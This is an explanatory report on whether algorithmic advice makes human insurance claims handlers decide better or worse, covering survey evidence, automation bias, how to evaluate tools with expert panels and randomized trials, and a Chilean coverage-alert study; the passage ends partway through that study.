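# Does algorithmic advice make people better or worse at deciding insurance claims?

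## What a claims decision is and where algorithmic advice enters

A claims decision is a ruling by an insurer or a benefit agency on whether to pay for something, such as an operation, lost wages or a damaged car, and how much to pay. The claims handlers who make these rulings are clerks, nurses, doctors and benefits officers. Many now use software that shows them an alert, a risk score, a summary of the file, a calculated amount or a recommended decision before they rule. Any of these is algorithmic advice if a person makes the final decision.

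Insurers have published little that would let an outsider judge whether the advice helps. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a Stanford University policy brief (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026), describes concrete evidence of how well the tools work in insurance as scarce. The available evidence comes from field and laboratory studies of particular decisions, and a single medical claim involves several such decisions.

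### One claim from request to appeal

Suppose a surgeon proposes to replace a 58-year-old woman's knee. Her health plan requires prior authorization, so it must approve the treatment before she has it. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from the US health policy research organization KFF, distinguishes prior authorization from concurrent review, which happens during care, and from claims review, which happens afterwards. Her case will go through all three kinds of review.

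The surgeon's office sends a request form and some records, often by fax. At intake, software can turn the pages into structured data, pull out basic facts about the patient and match them to her member file. Insurers described such tools to regulators in 16 US states, who surveyed 93 companies. The results appear in *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body. One insurer was exploring a tool that checks whether the medical records are complete. The advice here is an alert that, for example, the X-ray report is missing, and a clerk or nurse decides whether to send the request back.

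The request also needs codes, the standard labels for diagnoses and procedures on which coverage rules and prices depend. Hospital coders assign them, and software can propose them. KFF notes that visit records made by AI can help providers assign codes that are paid at higher rates. Insurers check the codes, and 27 of the 76 surveyed companies that sell individual major medical policies were using, planning to use or exploring AI to analyze codes for inpatient medical care. When a code is flagged as doubtful, an examiner decides whether to accept it, change it or ask for more records.

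Then a person or a program checks the request against the policy, including whether the plan covers the patient on that date, whether it covers this operation, and whether it requires a course of physiotherapy first. Insurers have long automated much of this work with decision trees, which apply fixed rules. KFF distinguishes these from newer AI systems that learn from past claims and predict the outcome of a coverage decision. When a request conflicts with the rules, the handler sees a warning and has to clear it.

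A nurse or doctor decides whether the operation is medically necessary, and the advice they receive at this stage can come close to a decision. One insurer described a tool that extracts information from scanned clinical documents and displays it for a clinician, who must still review and edit the output. Another uses software from Cohere, a vendor that processes authorization requests. The software compares the patient's attributes with past authorizations that clinicians reviewed and estimates the probability that the new request meets the standard of medical necessity. A reviewer may therefore see a summary, a score or a recommendation as soon as they open the file.

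The decision is to approve the request, deny it or approve something smaller. Approval is by far the most common result. *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (Stanford Health Policy, 2026) gives an approval rate above 93% between 2019 and 2023 for Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the federal health programme for older Americans. But denial rates ranged from 2% to 25% across insurers in 2025, according to *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026). Different patients and treatments may account for part of that range, but it is still too wide to assume that a given insurer's past decisions were correct, and a model like Cohere's learns from those decisions.

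After the operation, the patient moves to a rehabilitation hospital. A tool may predict when she can safely go home, and a reviewer decides whether the plan pays for more days. When the hospital sends its bill, the insurer repeats the coding and policy checks and also decides how much to pay. The algorithm's advice can be a calculated payment or a warning that a payment looks wrong. Some insurers told NAIC that they were exploring models that flag claims at risk of overpayment or underpayment for a person to examine, and one was researching software that checks the price against the original contract. Insurers refuse claims more often at this stage than they refuse prior authorization requests in Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* found that insurers on the federal marketplace denied 19% of in-network claims, with a range from 3% to 36%.

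An audit can reopen a bill. Half of the insurers in the individual market (38 of 76) were using, planning or exploring AI to detect possible fraud and refer claims for investigation, and 22 had deployed it. The software produces a score or an alert, for example about a duplicate bill, and an investigator decides whether to pursue it.

If the plan had refused the operation, the patient could have appealed to the plan and then to an independent reviewer. Patients and doctors can also get algorithmic advice at this stage. They can use AI to draft the appeal, and predictive tools can flag the denials most likely to be overturned. The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, was nearly 82% in the Medicare Advantage data that Mello and colleagues cite. Few patients appeal, so that figure does not describe denials in general.

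### Advice and automation

NAIC asked insurers to classify their models as automation, "augmentation" (the model suggests an answer and a person decides) or "support" (the model supplies information without suggesting an answer). Augmentation and support are both algorithmic advice, but full automation is not, because no person decides the case.

Of 84 companies that answered, 54 put the automated share of their models at zero and another 21 put it at 5%. These answers probably understate how common automation is. Fourteen companies placed all their models under "other", some explaining that they made no decisions with AI. The question also counted models rather than cases, and one model that approves routine requests can settle more cases than a dozen that summarize records. Elsewhere in the survey, 18 of the 76 insurers in the individual market were using software that decides claims automatically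 when it finds no sign of fraud.

Insurers mostly automate approvals rather than denials. In the individual market, 52 of the 76 insurers were using, planning or exploring AI to review prior authorizations for approval, and nine were doing so for denial. Several explained that their vendors are allowed to automate only approvals. Cohere, for example, calculates a probability score for each request and approves the request automatically if the score is above a set threshold. Otherwise a clinician can review the request, with the score serving as advice.

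Automated refusals have still occurred. KFF describes a case in which the US Department of Labor accused a large claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without assessing whether each was medically necessary. The software was not necessarily AI, and the case ended in a settlement that included a fund for the patients.

Automation also changes the work it leaves to people. If a reviewer would approve 93 of 100 requests, and software approves 80 of those before she sees them, she reads the remaining 20 and denies seven. Her denial rate rises from 7% to 35%, even though she judges exactly as she did before. Anyone who compares handlers before and after a new tool arrives has to know whether it also removed the easy cases.

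### How widely insurers use these tools

In the NAIC survey, which ran from October 2024 to January 2025, 84% of the 93 insurers said they used AI or machine learning somewhere in their operations. Mello and colleagues, citing the survey, report that 37% used AI for prior authorization, 44% for deciding claims and 56% for utilization management, the broader process of judging whether care is necessary and appropriate. Mello and colleagues' percentages match NAIC's counts only if the counts include insurers that expected to have a system running within a year.

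| Task | In production | Expected within a year | Both, as share of 93 insurers | In production only, as share of 93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorization | 18 | 16 | 37% | 19% |
| Deciding claims | 31 | 10 | 44% | 33% |
| Utilization management | 42 | 10 | 56% | 45% |

Insurers could tick more than one column, so even the sums are approximate. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memorandum by Pennsylvania's insurance commissioner, gives different percentages in production for the same tasks, at 29%, 62% and 70%. Those figures fit the same counts if one leaves out the insurers with no use or plan in the area. The survey also found 18 insurers with prior authorization systems in production, which is hard to reconcile with the 29 that said, in answer to a separate question about individual policies, that they had AI in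 production to review requests for approval. The survey supports only a rough estimate for prior authorization in early 2025, somewhere between a fifth and a third of large insurers.

Newer surveys have weaker samples, and their figures for overall use fall above and below NAIC's 84%. DataSpring's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chartbook Module*, with data from summer 2025, found that nearly 60% of medical plans used AI. For prior authorization, the figure was 44% when the question was about "transactions" and 78% when it was about "tasks". All the detailed percentages for medical plans are multiples of one ninth, which suggests that very few plans answered. A year later, Cotiviti's *2026 Healthcare AI Readiness Index* (2026) found that 97% of payers were piloting or using AI. Cotiviti sells technology to health plans, and *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (Rosanes,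 2026) reports that the survey reached 70 executives, including some from hospitals and other providers. It is safe to conclude that most large US health insurers now use AI for something, but how many individual claims decisions involve it is unknown.

Rosanes also reports that 60% of payers had employees using unauthorized AI tools. Some handlers may therefore be taking advice that their employer did not choose and cannot measure.

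Outside health insurance, Humphreys reports that 88% of car insurers, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers are using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. The surveys use different definitions, so the ranking means little. None of the surveys covers workers' compensation or public disability benefits.

### Why a person keeps the decision

The usual argument for a human decision-maker is that the software lacks information. For example, tools that assess when a patient can leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on her social supports at home, according to Stanford Health Policy. A model may also have learned from coverage rules that the insurer has since changed.

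This argument is weaker than it looks for much of claims work. Insurers have no direct access to patients' medical records and rely on summaries, which non-clinical staff at the doctor's office often prepare. A nurse who reads the same submission as the software has no extra facts about the patient. She may understand the facts better or learn more by phoning the surgeon, but both take time.

The law also often requires a person to be involved, at least in denials on medical grounds. Someone has to be accountable for a refusal. A doctor can give reasons that the patient can dispute, but it is hard to tell why a predictive model produced a particular result. Insurers in the NAIC survey strongly emphasized this point, and several said that their staff keep final authority over any decision to deny or reduce care.

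A person with formal authority to decide a claim may not examine it. Mello and colleagues worry that AI-written summaries give medical reviewers a preconceived notion of the right answer, and that insurers press reviewers to follow recommendations closely. The first problem is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. At least one insurer monitors how long its staff spend on decisions, because a very quick approval of the software's suggestion may mean that nobody read the file.

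### Better decisions and better judgement

The question of whether advice makes handlers better or worse can be about either decision quality or unaided judgement. Decision quality is how often the final decision matches the reference decision, with costly errors counting for more. The reference decision is the best available judgement of what the decision should have been, and it might come from an expert panel, an audit or a later outcome. Unaided judgement is what the same handler would decide, or is able to decide, without the advice.

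Algorithmic advice can improve people's decisions while weakening their own judgement. A nurse might decide 84 of 100 requests correctly before her employer introduces a summary tool, and 90 with it. If the tool broke down for a day two years later, she might get only 78 right. An insurer that cares only about today's output might accept this, but it is a problem for one that relies on her to catch the tool's mistakes.

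People can also err by relying on advice too much or too little. Over-reliance means following wrong advice when one's own judgement would have been right. Suppose the software recommends refusing the knee replacement because it found no record of physiotherapy. The nurse would have approved the request on her own, since the physiotherapy notes are on page 40, but she goes along with the refusal. Under-reliance means rejecting correct advice and making the wrong decision as a result. For example, an alert correctly warns that the hospital has billed twice for one operation, but the examiner is convinced that the bills concern different knees and pays both.

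An override is any decision to depart from what the system recommends or calculates. For example, an examiner might raise a computed payment because the hospital's contract includes a supplement for the implant. This corrects an error if the supplement applies, but creates one if the supplement expired last year. The number of overrides therefore cannot show by itself whether handlers use advice well.

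Complementarity means that a person and an algorithm together decide better than either does alone. Suppose the software alone would settle 85 of 100 claims correctly and the nurse alone would settle 80. The software catches duplicate bills that she misses, while she notices records that belong to another patient. If they settle 90 correctly together, they complement each other. If they settle 83, the advice has improved the nurse's decisions, but the insurer would have made fewer mistakes by using the software alone.

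## Measuring whether advice improved or worsened decisions

An insurer can test its advice by having handlers decide some claims with it and some without, then scoring all the decisions against the same reference. The evaluator should choose the reference decision before anyone knows which choice would make the tool look better, and should score people alone, the algorithm alone, and both together. The insurer should randomly assign which handlers or claims get the advice, or at least when they get it. Otherwise the tool may go to the most eager team, or arrive in the same month as a simpler policy. The evaluator should also separate the results by whether the advice was right, because this can change the conclusion about whether the tool helps.

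### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that an insurer takes 1,000 old claims that an expert panel has already ruled on. One handler decides each claim without advice, and another of similar experience decides it with advice. The software recommends the right decision on 900 of the claims and the wrong one on the other 100.

| Correct decisions | Advice right (900 claims) | Advice wrong (100 claims) | All 1,000 claims |
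|---|---|---|---|
| Handlers alone | 780 (86.7%) | 70 (70%) | 850 (85%) |
| Algorithm alone | 900 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 900 (90%) |
| Handlers with advice | 873 (97%) | 40 (40%) | 913 (91.3%) |

In the last column, advice raises handlers' accuracy from 85% to 91.3%. Handlers with advice also get 13 more claims right than the software alone, so there is some complementarity. But advice makes handlers worse on the 100 claims the software gets wrong, which are largely why the insurer keeps a person in the process. Handlers get only 40 of these right with advice, and would have got 70 right without it.

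*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that reported scores for people alone, the algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's advice. People with advice scored best in only 16 of them. The review covered decision tasks in general, not just insurance. An evaluator who leaves out the algorithm's own score cannot tell whether claims handlers with advice decide better than the algorithm would alone.

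To split the results, the insurer must also know what the software would have recommended on claims decided without advice, so it has to run the software on every claim and hide the output from handlers working alone. Wang and Baiocchi (2026) call this silent deployment in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*.

The example also shows how easily an evaluator can overcount over-reliance. With advice, handlers got 60 of the 100 wrongly advised claims wrong. If each claim has only two possible decisions, they agreed with the software on all 60, and the traditional method counts every one as over-reliance. But handlers working alone got 30 of the same 100 claims wrong, so the advice accounts for only 30 additional errors. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) contrasts the traditional method with newer ones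 that also account for the person's initial decision.

An evaluator can ask handlers to record a decision on each claim before they see the advice. Comparing this with the final decision shows where a handler changed her mind. Deciding first also makes her think the claim through, which may change how she uses the advice. If the insurer does not plan to ask for a first decision in daily work, the trial tests a different procedure from the one handlers will follow.

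### The break-even point

The same figures show how accurate the software has to be before it is worth showing to anyone. Let *r* be the share of claims on which the advice is right. Let *G* be the gain in handlers' accuracy on those claims (97 − 86.7 = 10.3 percentage points) and *L* the loss on the others (70 − 40 = 30 points). The overall effect of the advice is then

*r* × *G* − (1 − *r*) × *L*

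At *r* = 90%, this gives 9.3 − 3 = 6.3 points, the improvement in the table. The effect is zero when

*r* = *L* / (*G* + *L*) = 30 / 40.3 ≈ 74%

At these rates, advice makes decisions worse when it is right less than about 74% of the time. If it were right 70% of the time, for example, handlers would score 81.7% alone and 79.9% with advice.

Handlers with advice decide 97% of claims correctly when the software is right and 40% when it is wrong. At those rates, they are as accurate as the software alone when it is right on 93% of claims. Above that level, the insurer would make fewer errors by letting the software decide, though it may have legal or other reasons not to.

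So far, every error has counted the same. In the example, advice prevents 93 errors and causes 30. If each of the 30 does more than 3.1 times as much harm as each of the 93, the tool does more harm than good, even though it reduces the number of errors. This could easily happen if most of the errors it prevents are duplicate bills and most of the errors it causes are refused operations. Multiplying *L* by how many times as harmful the caused errors are as the prevented ones includes this difference in the formula. If they are three times as harmful, the break-even point rises from 74% to almost 90%.

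Advice that improves decisions on average can also worsen them for one type of claim, if the tool's accuracy on that type is below the break-even point. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 claims concern rare conditions, and the advice is right on only 60 of them. If handlers respond to it as they do on other claims, they will get about six more of these claims wrong than they would without it. The insurer could then switch the advice off for rare conditions and keep it for the rest.

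Laboratory research outside insurance has found a similar threshold. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier work in which automated aids that were right less than roughly 70–75% of the time could leave people worse off than no aid. The similarity to the example's 74% is a coincidence, because that figure depends entirely on the invented rates. An insurer has to measure *G* and *L* for its own handlers.

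It also has to measure them again when the software changes. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, which also concerns automation in general, reports that people depend on an aid more as it becomes more reliable, though by less than the improvement warrants. A better model could therefore make handlers less alert to its remaining mistakes. The evidence for that is mixed. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, an experiment outside insurance, found that people who received highly transparent advice were worse at rejecting wrong advice when the aid was more reliable, but that reliability had no significant effect overall.

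### Choosing the reference decision

All of these calculations assume that the right answer is known. For insurance claims, that answer could come from an expert panel, an audit, an appeal or a later outcome.

| Reference decision | What it can show | Main faults |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel on a random sample | Whether approvals and denials fit the rules and the file | Panels are slow and expensive, and experts disagree |
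| Routine audit | Errors under the insurer's own rules | Auditors often choose suspicious or costly claims, and usually see the original decision |
| Appeal | Whether a denial survives a challenge, sometimes with new evidence | Few people appeal denials, and nobody appeals a wrongful approval |
| Later outcome | What happened to the patient or the money | Outcomes take months, depend partly on luck and are often missing after a denial |

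An expert panel is usually the best choice if the insurer can afford one. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) had experts re-judge 250 refused prior authorization requests and 250 refused bills, drawn at random from one week of denials by 15 large insurers in June 2019. Coding experts read the case files, and doctors examined the medical records in a subset. They found that 13% of the refused requests and 18% of the refused bills met Medicare's coverage rules. According to Advisory Board (2022), a health care research company, the insurers had reversed only about 3% of the prior authorization denials.

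Even this standard was open to dispute. Some insurers applied internal clinical criteria that went beyond Medicare's rules, and HHS OIG acknowledged that federal guidance was not detailed enough to settle whether this was allowed. Insurers also said that some requests lacked enough documentation, but the panel's doctors found the existing records sufficient. A tool built on an insurer's internal criteria could satisfy the insurer's auditors but do badly with a panel like this one. The evaluator should write down in advance which rules the panel will apply and which documents it will read. The panel should see what the handlers could see if she wants to judge the handlers, or the full medical record if she wants to know whether patients got the care that the policy promised.

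The inspector general sampled only denials, so the figures don't show how often insurers approved something they should have denied. A test of a tool needs a random sample of approvals too, because the tool may reduce wrongful denials by increasing wrongful approvals, or the reverse. The panel should see neither the advice nor the handler's decision, since knowing the software's answer may bias the panel towards it and make the software look more accurate than it is. It also helps to have two experts judge some claims independently. If they agree on only nine claims in ten, a difference of 1.3 points between the software and the handlers is weak evidence that either is more accurate.

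Past decisions are the cheapest reference of all, but a tool that learned from them will score well by repeating the insurer's old mistakes.

### Why overturn rates mislead

Overturn rates are a convenient measure because a federal rule required many US health insurers to report them, along with denial rates and processing times, for 2025 by the end of March 2026. *Public prior authorization data short on insight*, a Becker's article on a KFF analysis, reports that the figures cannot be used to assess whether the decisions fit the coverage policies.

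Appeal outcomes are hard to use as a measure because so few patients appeal. Insurers on the federal marketplace refused about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, and patients appealed some 263,000, or three in every thousand, according to KFF. The insurers upheld 66% of the appealed denials. For prior authorization in 2025, MedCity News (2026) gives overturn rates of 43% on the marketplace and 47% in Medicaid managed care, the privately run part of public insurance for people with low incomes. NAIC consumer representatives (2026) report a range of 16% to 54% around the marketplace average. That range can't reliably rank insurers by how well they decide, because the patients who appeal are not a random sample of those refused.

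The two measures can differ widely, as they do for Medicare Advantage. The experts found errors in 13% of the prior authorization denials they reviewed, but JD Supra, a legal publisher, notes that the inspector general had earlier found about 75% of appealed denials overturned. Both figures can be accurate if wrongly refused patients are more likely to appeal. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, of which 130 are wrong, and appeals come from 40 of the patients it wrongly refused and 13 of those it rightly refused. If every appeal is decided correctly, 40 of the 53 appealed denials are overturned, or 75%.

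Now suppose patients start using AI to write their appeals, and 40 more people with weak cases appeal. The insurer loses 40 of 93 cases, so its overturn rate falls to 43%. If it had introduced a new tool for its reviewers that year, the tool would seem to have improved their decisions even though the decisions were the same.

A denial may also be reversed on appeal because of evidence the first reviewer never had. If a surgeon sends physiotherapy notes only with the appeal, the denial may have been reasonable on the original file. Appeals are still useful for finding examples of mistakes, and a sudden rise in reversals for one kind of treatment is a good reason to review a random sample of denials for that treatment.

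### Denied claims with no observable outcome

A denial often prevents the insurer from observing later outcomes, even though these seem more objective than anyone's opinion. If the plan pays for a knee replacement, it can find out a year later whether the patient walks better, but if it refuses and she goes without, nobody learns what the operation would have done for her. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. An insurer that looks only at approved operations may see the success rate rise when a tool causes more denials, even if many of the extra denials are wrong.

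Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, worked out what a randomized trial can still recover. Random assignment produces two groups with about the same number of patients whom the operation would help. If reviewers with advice approve ten fewer of those patients, they must have refused ten more of them. An invented trial with 1,000 requests in each group could produce these results:

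| | Without advice | With advice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, and the operation helped | 740 | 730 | −10 |
| Approved, and it did not help | 160 | 120 | −40 |
| Refused, but it would have helped | unknown | unknown | +10 |
| Refused, and it would not have helped | unknown | unknown | +40 |

The insurer learns that advice led to ten more wrongful refusals and 40 fewer wasted operations, apart from differences due to chance, although it never learns how many patients it wrongly refused in either group. Advice therefore reduced the total number of errors by 30. But it made decisions worse if the insurer considers a wrongful refusal more than four times as bad as a wasted operation.

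The method works only if the advice affects patients solely through the decision. A reviewer who tells a patient what the computer recommended could break that condition, because the patient may then act differently. The table also ignores what would have happened without surgery, so a patient who would have recovered just as well with physiotherapy counts as someone the operation helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the correct decision may depend on the outcomes under both choices, which would take stronger assumptions to estimate.

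The researchers applied the method outside insurance, to 1,891 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release each person without a deposit or demand cash bail, and saw a computer-made recommendation in randomly selected cases. In this interim analysis, the recommendations did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The software never decided a case alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. It would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. They found clear grounds for preferring the judge if unnecessary bail counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ended in a new arrest. At lower ratios, the comparison was inconclusive.

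### Agreement, speed and satisfaction

The Wisconsin judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, without becoming more accurate. Higher agreement shows only that advice influences people. In the worked example, handlers follow the advice on 933 of 1,000 claims. They could decide anywhere from 833 to 967 claims correctly, depending on which 67 recommendations they reject. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates how often people follow advice from how well they can tell when to follow it. Handlers who follow advice too rarely need a reason to trust it more. If they instead reject the wrong recommendations, they need better information about each claim, and more trust could make their decisions worse.

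Speed is easier to measure than accuracy, and insurers report it. According to Advisory Board (2026), KFF thinks that insurers' median response times for prior authorization partly reflect the growing use of AI and electronic systems. A quick answer helps someone waiting for an operation, so an evaluator should record how long each claim takes. But the median also falls when handlers stop reading the files. To check for this, the evaluator can send the expert panel a random sample of the fastest decisions and a sample of slower ones of the same type.

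Handlers' satisfaction has a similar weakness, since they may like a tool because it spares them the effort of checking. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes people who choose to rely on flawed automation to save mental effort for other tasks. A satisfaction survey can find a confusing screen or a missing button, but handlers who rarely learn whether their decisions were right cannot judge whether a tool has made them more accurate.

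### Handlers who see advice every day

A claims handler's response to advice may change with experience. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model how this might happen with a judge using a risk score. The judge may follow the score more readily if it appears on a larger share of cases. She may follow it less if it flags more people as high-risk than she has the capacity to act on, or if she sees it make mistakes. These are models rather than findings about claims handlers, but they matter to insurers because a trial's designer chooses the share of claims with advice, the alert threshold and the software version. A pilot that shows a few cautious alerts on one claim in five may be a poor guide to how handlers will respond when every claim carries an alert.

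Advice on some claims can also change how people decide claims that come without advice. Suppose a tool keeps reminding a nurse to look for physiotherapy notes, and she starts looking for them on her unadvised claims too. Those decisions improve, so the gap between advised and unadvised claims shrinks and the tool looks less useful than it is. The opposite can happen if she gets used to software that catches duplicate bills and stops checking for them herself. Her unadvised decisions then get worse, which makes the tool look better than it is. Wang and Baiocchi point out that an earlier analysis of the Wisconsin trial found no sign of such spillover but included the caveat that its test may have been too weak to detect it.

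Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial would have to separate, and the nurse from the previous section can illustrate them. She would have decided 84 of 100 requests correctly if she had never used the summary tool. After two years with it, she gets 90 right when it works and 78 when it breaks down. Suppose also that a similar nurse who first sees the tool at that point gets 88 right.

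| Effect | Comparison after two years | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Always advised against never advised | 90 − 84 = +6 |
| Immediate | Advised for the first time against never advised | 88 − 84 = +4 |
| Habituation | Always advised against advised for the first time | 90 − 88 = +2 |
| Skilling | Advice just withdrawn against never advised | 78 − 84 = −6 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. An ordinary trial estimates only this sum, so here it would show a gain of six points but not the nurse's loss of six points of unaided judgement. Estimating the two effects separately can also help identify a remedy. If advice harms decisions at first and habituation then helps, handlers probably need practice before they use the tool on live claims. If an early benefit fades, handlers may have begun to accept all the advice or ignore all of it, and Wang and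 Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which.

Few researchers have looked for these changes. Wang and Baiocchi's July 2026 review covered 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice from papers published since January 2023. Only 51 of the trials, or 18.6%, assessed whether the effect changed with repeated exposure or persisted after the advice stopped, although every trial exposed at least one person to advice more than once. Three quarters took place in a laboratory or used written cases, and more than half concerned medicine. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, and the median number of decisions per person was 28, which a busy claims handler might reach in a day or two. It was a rapid review, and an AI tool did the search and screening. One of the researchers checked the extracted data by hand and corrected the entry on repeated exposure for 36 trials, so the exact percentage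 is less certain than it looks.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-analyzed 74 studies from many fields. The typical study had one session, with a median of 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback about the correct answers. Ten studies gave feedback in at least some conditions, and only three of those tracked how people's use of the AI changed over time. With feedback, people and the AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, and without it they tended to do worse. The difference is tentative, and no study had varied feedback experimentally. Claims handlers may get feedback months later or never, so a trial that reveals the correct answer after every claim could overstate how quickly they would learn on the job.

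### Which trial design to use

The simplest design randomizes claims, so that each handler sees advice on some and not on others. It needs few handlers, because each serves as her own comparison, and 52 of the 274 trials in the review used it. It is also the design most exposed to spillover. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, the more handlers see the software's advice, the more inclined they become to agree with it, whether or not it is right. Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, half the claims carry advice, and seeing advice on every claim would eventually make handlers 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it than they were at first. The formula then implies that a long trial understates the benefit of full deployment by eight percentage points, because handlers who see advice on only half their claims don't become as inclined to agree with it. If the software's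 mistakes gradually lead handlers to ignore it, the same design overstates the benefit.

Randomizing handlers, so that some always get advice and others never do, prevents the same handler from deciding both advised and unadvised claims. Many of the 189 trials that randomized by person used this design. It can estimate the overall effect of deploying advice, but it cannot separate handlers' first responses to advice from the habits they form later, or show what happens after the advice is withdrawn.

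Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to measure those effects as well. Some handlers always have advice and some never do, as before. A third group starts without advice and receives it on staggered dates, and a fourth starts with it and loses it on staggered dates. Comparing handlers who have just lost advice with those who never had it gives the skilling effect. This design needs a larger trial, because handlers stop counting towards the estimate of the overall effect once they have switched. In their simulations of growing automation bias, the double wedge needed more than about 175 decision-makers to estimate the overall effect more accurately than randomizing claims did when the bias was strong, and more than about 3,700 when it was weak.

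An insurer with 40 nurses is better off randomizing the nurses. It could still learn something about lost skill by withdrawing the tool from a few randomly chosen nurses for a week at the end and sending their decisions to the same panel. Whatever the design, the analysis has to account for the similarity between decisions made by the same person. Ten thousand claims decided by 40 nurses contain much less information about nurses than ten thousand claims each decided by a different nurse.

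Handlers who sit together also exchange opinions about the tool. If one nurse tells a colleague without access which kinds of request it usually flags, the tool may influence the colleague's decisions too. That would bias the comparison between them, so the insurer may have to randomize whole teams or offices. It can do this during a normal rollout by randomly assigning each office a start date, which provides a comparison group without permanently denying anyone the tool. All the offices should keep the same rules for which claims software settles automatically, because an office that loses its easy claims will seem to get worse. They should also keep the same version of the software until the trial ends. This is hard to guarantee with large language models, whose answers vary with the handler's wording and may adapt to her over time. Wang and Baiocchi exclude such systems from the scope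 of their method.

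## Deciding coverage with a computer alert or fraud score

In 2019 a Chilean insurer tested a pop-up alert by giving it to randomly chosen clinics first and to the rest three months later. Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, used this rollout to measure how the alert changed doctors' coverage decisions. A panel at each clinic reviewed the doctors' decisions on real claims, so the researchers could also estimate whether the alert improved them. They concluded that it did, mostly because doctors approved fewer claims. Their figures are less conclusive about the workers whom the doctors refused.

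### A pop-up alert for doctors in Chile

Chilean law requires companies to insure their workers against work-related accidents and illnesses, including accidents on the way to work. The non-profit Asociación Chilena de Seguridad (ACHS) insures about 2.6 million people, around 40% of the country's salaried employees, and has 82 clinics. The doctor who treats an injured worker also decides whether the injury is work-related. If it is, ACHS pays for all treatment and replaces the worker's full salary from the first day off. If not, the worker has only ordinary health coverage, which replaces pay only from the fourth day, and loses access to the ACHS network, which workers strongly prefer to the public one.

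This decision is only partly medical. A torn ligament looks much the same whether it happened in a warehouse or on a football pitch, so the doctor has to consider how the accident happened, what the job involves and what condition the knee was in before. Many of the doctors have had little practice at this, because more than half leave ACHS each year, many to train as specialists.

To help them, ACHS trained a model on its coverage data from 2018 to June 2019 and used it to find diagnoses that were rarely work-related. When a doctor entered one of these, they saw a message that, based on past decisions by ACHS doctors, "the chosen diagnosis has a high probability of being ineligible for coverage". The doctor could ignore it. The diagnosis triggered the message, so the same message would appear whether the knee was injured in the warehouse or playing football. The .messages could only push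 doctors toward refusing coverage, because none appeared when a doctor was about to refuse a diagnosis that ACHS usually covers.

The alert was introduced in 25 clinics on 8 November 2019 and in the other 57 on 17 February 2020. The researchers excluded 134 doctors who had worked in both groups of clinics during the pilot. Their main analysis included only diagnoses that doctors had previously covered between 5% and 90% of the time, since an alert is unlikely to change a decision that nearly always goes the same way. That left about 64,000 visits, going back to January 2018, and doctors approved coverage in 35% of them.

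To estimate the alert's effect, the researchers first measured how much approvals for alert diagnoses changed in the pilot clinics after the alert was introduced. They subtracted the change in the other clinics, to remove the effect of anything nationwide, such as the summer holidays. Then they subtracted the same difference between clinics for diagnoses without an alert, to remove the effect of anything else that happened in the pilot clinics, such as the arrival of a strict new manager.

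By this measure, the alert reduced approvals by 3.9 percentage points, or 11%. Most of the drop came from diagnoses with middling coverage rates, where doctors had the most reason to be unsure. The alert is the likely cause, because the researchers found no such effect when they repeated the analysis with false start dates, randomly chosen clinics or randomly chosen diagnoses. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.4 to 7.4 points. These figures come from a February 2022 draft, and EconPapers' *Details about Jorge Ale-Chilet*, updated in July 2026, lists no later version.

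### What the review panel corrected

At each clinic, a panel of the head doctor, the administrative manager and an assistant meets daily to review the previous day's cases, and its rulings are final. An algorithm ranks the cases, and the panel works down the list until time runs out. The head doctor compares what the worker said at the admission desk with what he told the treating doctor. The manager looks for oddities in the story. If a worker says he was hurt moving a 100-kilogram box, for example, the manager considers whether the worker's company has boxes like that. The panel can also ask a safety specialist to visit the site.

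Before the alert, the panel reversed the doctor's decision in about 3% of visits. The alert reduced this by 1.9 percentage points, or 63%. Doctors seem to have become better at picking out the approvals that the panel would reject, because refusing more people at random would have reduced reversals by only about 11%, in line with the fall in approvals.

But the panel almost never overturns a doctor's refusal. It did so in only 0.3% of visits. The table combines the two estimates to follow 100 workers with alert diagnoses from the doctor's decision to the final one. It starts from the sample averages and assumes that every reversal withdrew an approval, which is nearly true.

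| Per 100 visits | Without the alert | With the alert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor approves | 35 | 31.1 | −3.9 |
| Panel withdraws the approval | 3 | 1.1 | −1.9 |
| Worker has coverage in the end | 32 | 30 | −2 |

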